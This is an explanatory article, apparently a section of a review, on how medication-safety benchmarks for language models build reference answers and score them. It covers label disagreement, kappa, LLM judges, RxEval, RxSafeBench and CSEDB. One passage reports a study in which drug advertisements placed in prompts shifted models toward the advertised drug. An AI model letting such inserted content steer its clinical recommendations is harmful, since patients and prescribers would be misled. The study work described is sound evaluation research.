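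Other slips affect how dangerous the errors look. The numbers of D and X cases in the list format seem to be swapped between the dataset description and the results, so the accuracy reported for X, the most dangerous category, may actually be for D. In their discussion, the researchers put the share of missed X interactions at 24% to 30%, but their results give about 20% to 26%. They also say they ran the experiments in triplicate, although they ran each prompt nine times.

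In the two-drug format, recall is the share of correct labels that the model accepted as correct. Blotske and colleagues describe it as the share of true interactions that the model identified, but half of the correct labels were "no known interaction". A hospital therefore cannot read LLaMA3-70B's recall of 61.7% as the share of interactions that the model would catch.

None of this makes the reference answers wrong. The researchers have posted the datasets publicly, so others can rerun the tests.

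### Labels that describe a sentence

Blotske and colleagues built their own dataset because they distrusted existing ones, especially DDI-Corpus, which researchers have used to train and test models. They object that DDI-Corpus lists warfarin and Coumadin as having no relation, although Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin. It also labels the combination of aspirin and other anti-inflammatory painkillers as "no relation" or "advise", depending on the article, and many of its drugs are no longer on sale.

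Herrero-Zazo, Segura-Bedmar and colleagues collected 792 texts from the drug database DrugBank and 233 abstracts from Medline, an index of medical research, for *The DDI corpus* (2013). One pharmacist marked the drugs and the 5,028 interactions between them sentence by sentence, and a second repeated the work on 2,000 sentences. They recorded whether each sentence states an interaction and, if so, whether it gives the mechanism, the effect, some advice or no detail.

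A sentence that only gives Coumadin as another name for warfarin states no interaction, so "no relation" is the correct label for it. The label is dangerous only when someone reads it as a fact about the drugs, because a patient who took both would be taking a double dose of a blood thinner. Even a benchmark labeled by pharmacists doesn't test clinical knowledge if nobody asked them clinical questions. The criticism by Blotske and colleagues is therefore fair to anyone who uses the corpus to test clinical knowledge, but less fair to its makers, who built it to test whether software can extract statements from text.

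### Measuring agreement

Herrero-Zazo and colleagues did publish how well their two pharmacists agreed, using Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both answer "interaction" most of the time will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two pharmacists judge whether the drugs in each of 100 pairs interact. Both say "interaction" for 70 pairs and "none" for 15. Of the remaining 15 pairs, only the first pharmacist says "interaction" for 8, and only the second does for 7. They agree on 85% of the pairs.

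The first pharmacist said "interaction" for 78 pairs and the second for 77. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said "interaction" for 0.78 × 0.77 = 60.1% of pairs and "none" for 0.22 × 0.23 = 5.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.1%, and kappa is (0.850 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.57.

*Validation of an updated French national tool for reporting pharmacist interventions* gives a scale on which kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and higher values almost perfect. These labels are conventions, and kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the same two pharmacists had agreed on 43 interactions and 42 harmless pairs, they would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. A benchmark should therefore report the raw counts along with kappa.

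Herrero-Zazo and colleagues found that annotators agreed on interactions in the Medline abstracts with a kappa of 0.55 to 0.72. *Exploring convolutional neural networks for drug–drug interaction extraction* reports a kappa of 0.83 for the simpler DrugBank texts and treats agreement between annotators as an upper bound on how well software can do. This is a reason not to read much into the last few points of a score. The bound is not strict, though, because a consensus of several people can be more reliable than any one of them, and a model can match that consensus better than a single pharmacist does.

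### How far references and experts disagree

The two pharmacists working on DDI-Corpus only had to agree on what a sentence meant. Judging whether the drugs themselves interact is harder, and even commercial references differ. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, looked up six common antidepressants in Micromedex, Lexi-Interact, Epocrates, Medscape and Drugs.com. Of the drugs that at least one checker listed as interacting with a given antidepressant, only 12% to 20% appeared in all five.

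They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is similar to kappa but less affected by an uneven mix of cases, and got values between 0.16 and 0.24. In the example of the two pharmacists, AC1 would be 0.77. The checkers' severity ratings also differed. Three checkers rate the combination of the antibiotic clarithromycin and the antidepressant fluvoxamine as a severe interaction, while Lexi-Interact rates it as moderate and Drugs.com as minor.

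Agreement rose for all six antidepressants when Xu and colleagues left out Lexi-Interact, which belongs to the same family of references as Lexidrug. Lexi-Interact may have better evidence than the checkers it differs from, but a model could still lose points on the benchmark by Blotske and colleagues for answers that most other references support. This risk is greatest in the two-drug format, where the exact category decides the answer. All three models also did worst in that format.

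Studies of real prescriptions also find that drug interaction databases disagree. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together, the databases identified 1,143 interacting pairs, but only 107 appeared in all three. Even for those 107, agreement (kappa) was 0.16 on severity and 0.06 on what to do about the interaction. For example, Micromedex rates the interaction between the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the blood thinner dabigatran as major and advises avoiding the combination, while the other two rate it as minor and advise no action.

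Some of this gap comes from the method, because Shareef and colleagues had to fit each company's wording into common categories, and "use with caution" may not mean the same thing everywhere. But national references also differ. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* reports that Micromedex gives a critical rating to just under half of the interactions that the British National Formulary, the standard British drug guide, rates as critical.

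Replacing the reference with an expert does not settle the matter. In *Validation of a transparent decision model to rate drug interactions*, a clinical pharmacologist and Micromedex gave the same rating in 89 of 200 cases, partly because Micromedex had no information on 62 of them. Experts also disagree with each other, and how much depends on the question. The French validation study had pharmacists classify the problems in 60 written scenarios, first with people inside the project and then with outsiders:

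| Problem | Kappa, insiders | Kappa, outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug reaction | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Dose too high or too frequent | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Dose too low or too infrequent | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Drug not needed | 0.27 | 0.27 |

So pharmacists can write fairly dependable reference answers about adverse reactions and overdoses. They agree much less on underdoses, such as the reduced cefepime dose left in place after dialysis begins, and least on whether the patient needs the drug at all. A benchmark for comprehensive medication management has to include all of these, so a single kappa for the whole test would not show which reference answers are least dependable.

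Clinicians also agree poorly when they judge how important an intervention was or whether harm was avoidable. In *Targeting antimicrobial restriction*, seven pharmacists and physicians rated the relevance of 30 interventions by hospital pharmacists and reached only slight agreement. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether 50 adverse reactions had been avoidable, with an overall kappa of 0.31. Kappa between individual reviewers ranged from 0.12 to 0.75, so a benchmark's answers could change a good deal with the choice of reviewers.

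Practice and clearer rules help reviewers agree. In *Evaluation of the reliability of the criteria for assessing prescription quality*, fourteen pharmacists in China judged three successive sets of prescriptions, and their agreement (median kappa) rose from 0.61 to 0.80. The annotators of the *Translational drug-interaction corpus* had extra training between two rounds of labelling, and their agreement on the most disputed item rose from 0.65 to 0.93. But training teaches people to apply the same rules, so higher agreement does not guarantee that the rules are right.

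### Other sources of reference answers

Because expert review takes so much effort, many benchmark makers get their answers elsewhere. The easiest way is to copy them from a textbook or database. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) takes its types of prescription error from pharmacy references. *MedGuardBench* (2026) takes drug interactions from the public database DDInter, and drugs unsuitable for older people from the Beers criteria, a list kept by the American Geriatrics Society.

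Anyone can trace such an answer to its source and update it when the source changes. But the test then measures agreement with one reference, and the references disagree. For one of its tests, *MedGuardBench* samples 1,000 drug pairs and checks them against a fixed healthy patient. It leaves minor interactions out of the safe-or-unsafe scoring, much as Blotske and colleagues leave out category B. This excludes the disputed cases, which pharmacists still have to deal with at work.

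Reference answers can also come from the orders doctors actually wrote, as in RxEval, a benchmark of whole patient cases. Hospitals already have millions of these orders, which reflect real patients with many conditions. However, an order shows what one doctor did, which may not have been best. If a doctor forgot to raise the cefepime dose after dialysis began, a model that raised it would lose points. A model would also lose points for choosing a different but equally effective antibiotic. The doctor may also have acted on something missing from the record, such as the patient's refusal of an injection.

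The newest source of reference answers is another language model. *OpenDDI* (2026) prompts a model as a pharmacology expert, gives it two drugs and a description of a drug-drug interaction (DDI), and asks it to "confirm if this DDI exists" with a yes or no. A model can label thousands of pairs this way in an afternoon, but the word "confirm" may bias it toward agreeing with the description. If it labels a false interaction as real, a better model that correctly answers no will be marked wrong.

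### What wrong labels do to a score

An audit of MedCalc-Bench shows how large this problem can become. The benchmark has models calculate medical scores from patient notes, and some of those scores guide drug doses. In one question, an 87-year-old man weighs 48 kg and has 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, in his blood. The model has to estimate his creatinine clearance, which doctors use to adjust doses for kidney function. For a man, the formula is:

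(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (53 × 48) / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 mL per minute

To produce the labels, the benchmark's makers used GPT-3.5 to match notes with questions and GPT-4 to extract the values from each note, then ran scripts that calculated the scores. An answer within 5% of the label counts as correct.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test questions in three stages, the first two using Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, the model, with web search, examined each label and the working behind it five times. It found a likely error in 26.6% of them. In the second, the model calculated each answer without seeing the old label, and the team kept the result if at least four of five runs agreed or nearly agreed. This stage put the share of wrong or unanswerable questions at 27.3%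 or more.

In the last stage, three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed questions. Each question went to one physician, who saw neither the original label nor the recalculated one. The physicians' answers matched the recalculated label in 37 cases and the original label in 10.

The errors came from every step of the original process. GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein, and so recorded an impossible value. A faulty script counted one item twice in a consciousness score. Another question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The right response is to refuse, but the benchmark's reference answer was a number.

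If 27% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores about 73%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 66% unless it shares some of the labels' mistakes. Wrong labels also shrink the differences between models. Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026 and found that the original labels understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. They believe Anthropic used the original labels for the scores it published when it launched its healthcare product that January.

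Training on wrong labels can also make a model worse. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the physicians' 50 questions, the copy trained on the recalculated labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher. A developer who trains a model on a faulty medication benchmark may therefore teach it the benchmark's errors, which would raise its score on that benchmark.

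The physicians in the audit saw only disputed questions, so the 80% error rate for the original labels applies only to those questions. The new labels come from a language model and differed from the physicians' answers in 13 of the 50 cases. Most of the 16-to-23-point correction depends on these labels, so part of it could reflect mistakes common to Gemini and the models it helped to grade. Even so, two differently designed checks found nearly the same error rate, and the physicians clearly favoured the new labels.

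Some questions had no single right answer. For example, doctors compare opioids by converting doses into the equivalent amount of morphine. Under older US guidance, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. Under current guidance, they multiply by 4.7, with a warning that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. A methadone dose of 80 mg a day is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. Some states still appear to use the older rule, so a fair question has to specify which one applies.

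### Language models as graders

Even with good reference answers, a grader has to decide whether a model's free-text answer matches them. Researchers increasingly give this job to a second language model, often called an LLM judge, because it is faster than a clinician. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well LLM judges agree with clinicians. In one study it cites, by Croxford and colleagues, a model graded a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. The model's scores agreed well with the physicians' scores, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82.

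Graders do best on facts they can check. Chung and colleagues built VeriFact, a system that compares statements in hospital notes with the patient's record. It agreed with the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7% of sentences. The clinicians agreed with each other 66.6% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the type of statement.

Harm and omissions are much harder. Diekmann and colleagues had three experts rate each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions and then gave the same answers to five models. Genovese and colleagues report the models' average agreement with the experts:

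| What the models judged | Average agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Fit with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 95.4% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Extent of harm | 70.0% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |

The figures are high partly because serious faults were rare, so a grader that approved every answer would often have been right. However, when the researchers added 35 plausible but false answers, the models caught nearly all of them.

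For drug orders, the low figures matter most because an order can be correct in every word and still be dangerous if it leaves out magnesium or a follow-up blood test that the patient needs. A grader that overlooks missing content would pass it. Clinicians can help by listing in advance what a safe answer must contain, so that the grader checks for specific items instead of rating the danger unaided. In another study in the review, detailed guidelines cut a GPT-4o grader's average error from 1.20 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 3.

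Model graders may also favour text that resembles their own. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 grader that scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even when people preferred the human-written ones. A panel of smaller models from different companies agreed with people more often than GPT-4 alone did, but its makers tested it on general questions, not medical ones. Anyone running a medication benchmark should therefore have pharmacists grade a sample of the same answers, including plenty of dangerous ones, and publish how often the model grader missed the dangerous answers.

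### Cost, delay and mistaken experts

One objection to relying on clinicians is that their time is scarce. In the VeriFact study, three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements, or more than seven minutes of clinician time per statement. New drugs and guidance may also make some of a large benchmark's answers wrong before experts finish it.

The time clinicians need depends heavily on the task. Three pharmacists reviewing 750 interaction scenarios make 2,250 judgements, which would take about 113 hours at three minutes each. That is a small amount of work given how many patients may rely on the models, and the same test can be used for every later model. Whole patient cases with fifteen drugs would take far longer, so it becomes important to save time as Ye and colleagues did, by using software to find the doubtful labels and having physicians review only those.

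Their method should also have physicians check a random sample of the labels that look fine. When the old and new labels agreed, no physician checked them, although both could have been wrong in the same way. The five runs that voted on each answer came from one model, so they could all make the same mistake. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a benchmark, like a clinical guideline, needs regular correction after its release.

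The objection that experts can be wrong is harder to answer. Consensus removes individual mistakes but not errors that the whole profession shares, and the most senior person may prevail in a discussion. Patients' outcomes could in principle show whether the experts are right, but few drug pairs have good outcome data, and Shareef and colleagues did not compare the databases' warnings with harm that occurred. For most questions, the realistic alternatives to expert consensus are a single reference or a model's opinion, both of which can also be wrong.

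Benchmark makers can at least record disagreement by having each clinician answer before seeing the reference or the others' views, and storing those first answers alongside the agreed one. Ye and colleagues suggest that where clinicians differ, a spread of answers may describe the truth better than a single value. A benchmark could then score an order by the share of clinicians who would accept it. If six of ten pharmacists accepted hydralazine twice daily, the order would earn 0.6, while a tenfold overdose of warfarin would earn nothing.

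## Tests on whole patient cases

A model that knows every formulation and interaction can still choose the wrong drugs for a patient. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case that shows why. A 68-year-old man enters hospital with pneumonia. He has diabetes, gout, chronic lung and kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, takes eight drugs at home, and has had a rash from penicillin. On the third day his doctors stop his intravenous antibiotic and have to decide what to give him next.

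The patient's creatinine is 1.9 mg/dL, slightly above his usual level, so gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, is a poor choice. Levofloxacin suits the infection and avoids his allergy, but it can strengthen the effect of warfarin, the blood thinner he takes for an irregular heartbeat. His doctors stopped the warfarin on admission and now have to weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding. The facts of the case also change during his stay, as his creatinine was 2.3 mg/dL when he arrived. Another doctor might reasonably pick a different antibiotic, so the case may have more than one right answer.

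Chen, Jiang and colleagues also measured how much doctors' drug orders change during a hospital stay, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from a US hospital. On average, only 5.4% of the drugs ordered at either of two times in the same stay were ordered at both. This figure overstates the change in treatment, because doctors don't reorder a drug that continues. Still, a single list of drugs for the whole stay would be a poor reference answer.

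### An early test in intensive care

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) gave whole cases to four models in the autumn of 2023. Companies have since replaced all four, so the scores are out of date, but the problems of interpreting them remain.

Critical care clinicians wrote eight cases with laboratory values, vital signs, and home and current drugs. A panel chose the best drug list for each case by majority vote. The researchers showed each model one case with the panel's list, then asked for lists for the other seven. Seven critical care pharmacists, who did not know which model had written each list, marked every drug "continue" or "discontinue" and gave a reason. They also recorded whether each list contained a life-threatening recommendation.

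| Model | Drugs listed, all cases | Errors per regimen (median) | Errors per drug listed | Reviews reporting a life-threatening recommendation | Regimens with at least one such review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 106 | 4.1 | 27% | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 4.6 | 36% | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 7 of 7 |
| Claude-2 | 78 | 4.9 | 44% | 28 of 49 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 |
| Llama-2-70b | 111 | 6.9 | 43% | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 6 of 7 |

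Pharmacists reported life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of their reviews, which the abstract presents as percentages of regimens. Each model wrote seven regimens, and seven pharmacists reviewed each one. For GPT-4, eight of the 49 reviews reported a danger. Those eight were spread over three regimens, so at most one regimen could have been judged dangerous by a majority of the pharmacists. The share of GPT-4's regimens that were dangerous is therefore 43% if one pharmacist's report is enough, and at most 14% if a majority must agree.

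Seven regimens is also a very small sample. If three of the seven were dangerous, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. The paper's significance tests treat the 49 reviews as independent, which makes the differences between models look more certain than they are.

"Error" is a broad category here. The pharmacists made 222 objections to the drugs GPT-4 recommended. In 140 of them they wanted a better option, such as a blood pressure drug taken once a day instead of twice, and in 68 they saw no need for the drug. The other 14 included any overt mistakes. Regimens with more drugs also tend to have more errors. Llama-2-70b had far more errors per regimen than Claude-2, but almost the same number per drug.

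The study's main weakness is that it has no human comparison. The models' lists were not mixed with regimens written by other clinicians, so we don't know how many objections a competent colleague's list would have drawn. Four objections per regimen might be much worse than a colleague's list or only a little worse. The panel's own lists could not serve as that comparison, because the pharmacists used them as the standard.

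Some recommendations were clearly dangerous. One model advised a 250 mL dose of highly concentrated (23.4%) saline for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, when the usual dose is 30 mL. Other recommendations showed that the models had trouble accounting for changes over time. GPT-3.5 recommended the standard large infusion for sepsis for a patient who had already received it. Models also tended to copy current drugs as written. For example, they listed norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, at a fixed rate instead of one that staff adjust to reach a target.

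### Real orders as multiple-choice questions

RxEval is much larger, with 1,547 questions about 584 patients from MIMIC-IV. Each question is set at a moment when a doctor wrote new orders. The model receives the patient's history, allergies and home drugs, then a timeline of earlier orders, blood results, procedures and scans. It has to pick the orders the doctor wrote from a list of options, each with a drug, dose and route, without being told how many to pick.

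Models from the GPT-5 series created five wrong options for each question, tailored to the patient:

1. A model writes out the reasoning behind a correct order, linking each step to a fact in the record, and a second check confirms that the facts are there.
2. The model ignores or changes one step and chooses the drug that would then make sense. If it ignores a penicillin allergy, for example, it may arrive at amoxicillin-clavulanate.
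3. A last check discards options that nothing in the record rules out, and options that anyone could reject without knowing the patient.

The data licence forbids publishing real patients' records, so the sample question uses the invented 68-year-old:

| Option | In the answer key | Facts that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Levofloxacin 750 mg by mouth | Yes | Pneumonia, penicillin allergy |
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate 875 mg by mouth | No | Penicillin allergy |
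| Gentamicin 360 mg intravenously | No | Weak kidneys |
| Metformin 1,000 mg by mouth | No | Weak kidneys |
| Enoxaparin 40 mg under the skin | Yes | Risk of clots in hospital |
| Warfarin 5 mg by mouth | No | Interaction with levofloxacin |
| Allopurinol 300 mg by mouth | Yes | Gout, taken at home |
| Amlodipine 5 mg by mouth | Yes | High blood pressure, taken at home |
| Metoprolol 25 mg by mouth | No | Lung disease, low blood pressure on arrival |

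A pharmacist could dispute this answer key. The patient's clotting test result is still in the usual target range for warfarin, and the timeline doesn't record an end to the heparin injections that began on the first day. Adding enoxaparin, another blood thinner, could raise his risk of bleeding.

The options also leave out how often the patient takes each drug. Under the US labelling, patients with moderately reduced kidney function take this dose of levofloxacin every 48 hours instead of every 24, so a model can choose the right option without knowing the right schedule. The option "cefepime 2 g intravenously" could similarly mean a dose every 8, 12 or 24 hours. Because every option is a drug to give, the model never has to identify which current drug to stop.

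| Model | Exactly right | Chosen options that were right | Right options that it chose | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46.1% | 76.5% | 84.6% | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 80.4% | 69.0% | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 57.9% | 68.3% | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 36.7% | 71.5% | 45.2 |
| Random choice | 1.1% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 31.3 |

Of the 16 models, Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest F1 score and Llama-3.1-8B the lowest. The abstract gives 46.1% as the best rate of exactly right answers, but both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 (47.9%) did better. GPT-5 chose fewer wrong drugs than Gemini-3.1-Pro but missed about twice as many right ones. Which of the two is safer depends on whether the wrong drugs or the missing ones would do more harm, and the F1 score counts all these errors equally, however harmful they are.

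Exact answers became rare as the number of correct drugs grew. GPT-5 chose exactly the right drugs on 69.2% of questions with one correct drug, but on only 6.0% of those with seven or more. Some of these failures may come from errors in the benchmark. A physician checked 95 options marked wrong, from 19 questions, and found three debatable. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, about 15% of questions contain an option marked wrong that a reasonable doctor might choose. The physician did not check the options marked correct.

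Chen, Jiang and colleagues designed the wrong options so that a model could rule them out only by reasoning about the individual patient. Their results suggest that this only partly worked, because a model could still answer many of the questions with half the case missing. When they removed the whole hospital timeline, GPT-5-Mini's F1 score fell from 71.3 to 63.9, still twice the score for random choice. Removing the patient's history instead had a similar effect.

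The most useful finding for hospitals is that repeating the patient's allergy list at the end of the prompt prevented most allergy mistakes. Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose a drug on the list in 137 answers between them, but avoided the mistake in 117 of those cases when the researchers repeated the list. Those 117 errors evidently came from missing a line in a long record rather than from a lack of knowledge. Newer models also make such mistakes. For example, GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug.

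### Simulated consultations with hidden risks

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *RxSafeBench* from conversations between doctors and patients written by a language model, because real patient records are hard to obtain and share. They collected drug uses, contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe) and interactions from medical websites, and built one risk into each conversation. The patient sometimes states the risk and sometimes only implies it. The model under test then chooses among a drug that does not treat the illness, one that treats it but is unsafe for this patient, and one that treats it safely. Of the 2,443 cases, 1,063 involve a contraindication and 1,380 an interaction.

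DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B scored lowest on contraindications, at 34.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest on interactions, at 22.3%.

On interactions, seven of the eight models scored below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. A model that could rule out the useless drug but not detect the risk would get about half the questions right by guessing between the other two. The seven models therefore seem to have tended to choose the unsafe drug. The test's design may encourage this, because the researchers generated each conversation around the unsafe drug, so the patient's details may fit it best.

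The answer key may also be wrong in places. The researchers counted a drug as safe if its database entry did not include the risk built into the conversation. But a real interaction can be missing from the database, and the drug may be unsafe for the patient for another reason. GPT-4, rather than clinicians, rated the cases for realism and correctness, and the researchers kept the best-rated ones. GPT-4 then got fewer than a third of the interaction questions right, so its high ratings are weak evidence that the answers are correct.

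### Free-text answers and scoring lists

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB). It has 2,069 open questions in Chinese, covering 26 hospital departments, which models answer in free text. Thirty-two specialist physicians revised the questions and wrote the criteria for scoring the answers.

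The criteria belong to 30 measures, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness, weighted from 1 to 5 by how serious the consequences could be. The weight is 5 for ignoring a severe allergy, 4 for miscalculating a dose, and 3 for choosing a dose that does not fit the patient's organ function. Unlike in RxEval, a serious mistake therefore lowers the score more than a minor one.

Six models from the first half of 2025 averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness. They scored 13.3% lower on the questions with the two highest weights than on the rest. MedGPT came first with 91.2% on safety, while the other five averaged about 47%. MedGPT is made by the Chinese company Medlinker, which employs the paper's first author. MedGPT may be safer than the other models, but its score may also reflect Medlinker's better knowledge of what the test rewards, since the company helped write it.

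Wang and colleagues also measured how bad a model's worst answer was likely to be, which matters because a hospital that uses a model to answer thousands of questions a day will get bad answers as well as average ones. They asked each model 60 of the questions ten times and calculated the expected lowest score among *k* of the ten answers. When *k* was ten, this score was about 0.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and below 0.1 for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the temperature to 1.0 to bring out this variation, and the answers varied less at 0.2.

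DeepSeek-R1 also graded the answers, including its own. When three other models did the grading, they ranked the six models in the same or nearly the same order. On a sample of cancer questions, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with physicians about as well (kappa 0.42) as the physicians agreed with each other (0.45). It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician, but this level of agreement also means that a grade on a single answer is not very dependable.

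The software company Doximity takes a similar approach. It has published 500 clinical cases with their scoring rules, 50 of them on drug safety. In one case, a woman taking the antidepressant fluoxetine develops an irregular heartbeat, and the question is whether to start flecainide. A good answer recognizes that fluoxetine can raise flecainide to a dangerous level and advises against starting it. A language model decides for each point on the list whether the answer contains it. In most of the cases, the score is:

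score = (points for good items found − points for harmful items found) / all points for good items

Scores below 0 count as 0. Suppose the good items are worth four points in total and recommending a harmful drug subtracts two. An answer that includes every good item but also recommends the harmful drug scores (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. An answer with half the good items and no harmful advice also scores 0.5, although it may be much safer.

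Publishing the scoring rules lets outsiders find flaws in a test. At least nine of the 50 drug safety cases depend on the same interaction, between methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A model that can identify this interaction has an advantage in almost a fifth of the cases. One scoring list gives one point for recognizing "that St." and a second for the rest of the sentence, which is about St John's wort. A program probably split the text at the full stop, and the error was not corrected.

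### Advertising and the choice between good drugs

Even a careful scoring list can miss a change in a model's preference among several acceptable drugs. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York showed this in *Ad-verse Effects*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the team gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. Some prompts contained only the case, while others had a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement immediately before it.

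The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The researchers collected 258,559 responses, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The advertisement described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), a French account of the study. The share rose from 0% to 100% in four combinations of model and drug, two of which involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

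The average combines very different results from the three companies' models. The three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 percentage points, OpenAI's models shifted by 3 to 18, and the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. These were the versions available in February 2026, and all three companies have released newer models since.

The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. A benchmark that accepts any appropriate drug would therefore give many of these models the same score whether or not they saw an advertisement. Reading the explanations would not help much either, since only 29.9% of the free-text answers the researchers examined mentioned the advertisement. Omar and colleagues found the influence by running the same cases with and without the advertisements.

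The study does not show that advertising changes what patients take. The researchers put the advertisement directly in the prompt, and a company could prevent this by keeping advertisements away from the model. But a model could also prefer certain products without an advertisement in the prompt. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes about 880,000 drug recommendations by five models. For a given disease and active ingredient, the models' first choice was the same product in 97.5% of cases on average, even though several products were available. The models tended to prefer original brands to generics, which could raise costs even if no single answer was wrong.

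### What each format hides

Chen, Jiang and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-text orders are hard to score. Several drugs may be acceptable, such as metoprolol or carvedilol for heart failure, and drugs have many names and abbreviations. A fixed list of answers removes both problems, and anyone can recompute the score.

But the list of options can also prompt a model to choose enoxaparin when it would not otherwise have suggested preventing clots. The format also gives the model no chance to invent a tablet strength, confuse two schedules or ask for a missing blood result. In RxSafeBench, it cannot even decline to prescribe. A good multiple-choice score therefore does not show that the model would write a safe order on its own.

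*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, suggests how much a list of answer options can leave out. The models named 494,328 treatments and other measures in 35,055 free-text answers, or about 14 per answer. Only 40.2% of these matched an option on the lists that the models also rated. Some of the rest were drug classes or brand names that the software could not match, but others were things a prescriber needs, such as laboratory monitoring. The two formats partly agreed, in that the models tended to give higher ratings to the options they recommended more often.

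A long free-text answer can earn points by mentioning every possible precaution, even if a busy doctor would miss the important one. The score also depends on the grader, and language models used as graders often miss omissions.

The tests score such omissions differently. Suppose a model recommends enoxaparin, allopurinol and amlodipine for the 68-year-old but omits the antibiotic, so that his pneumonia may come back. In the study by Chase and colleagues, the pharmacists judged each drug on the list, so this list could have had no errors. Only their rating of the whole regimen might have reflected the omission. In RxEval, the answer would get an F1 score of 86, the same as if the model had instead omitted allopurinol, his gout drug. CSEDB has a measure for leaving out or stopping a high-risk drug, with the maximum weight of 5, but it detects the omission only if the physicians who wrote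 the criteria thought of that drug.

Testers could learn more by running the same cases in both formats, first asking for a complete set of orders in free text and then, in a new session, showing the list of options. If a model picks levofloxacin from the list but leaves it out of its own orders, it can identify the treatment but cannot be relied on to suggest it without the list.

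## Scoring by the measures used for predictive models

Scoring is simpler when a model checks an order instead of writing one, because the prescriber has already chosen the drug and dose and the model only has to decide whether the order is unsafe. Hospitals already use predictive software for yes-or-no questions like this, and Henry and colleagues want language models to meet the standards applied to that software. Those standards are a few ratios, and the same program can look excellent or nearly useless depending on which ratio is used.

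### Five measures from one table

Suppose a program checks 492 orders, of which clinicians consider 311 unsafe and 181 safe:

| | Unsafe orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 295 | 36 | 331 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 145 | 161 |
| Total | 311 | 181 | 492 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe orders that the program flags, here 295 of 311 (94.9%). Specificity is the share of safe orders that it leaves unflagged, here 145 of 181 (80.1%).

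A doctor who sees an alert doesn't know whether the order is actually unsafe, so the doctor needs to know how often alerts are correct. Of the 331 flagged orders, 295 are unsafe, a positive predictive value of 89.1%. Of the 161 unflagged orders, 145 are safe, a negative predictive value of 90.1%.

For alerts, the F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × true alerts / (2 × true alerts + false alerts + missed unsafe orders)

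For this program, it is 590 / (590 + 36 + 16) = 91.9%. The formula does not include the 145 safe orders that the program left alone.

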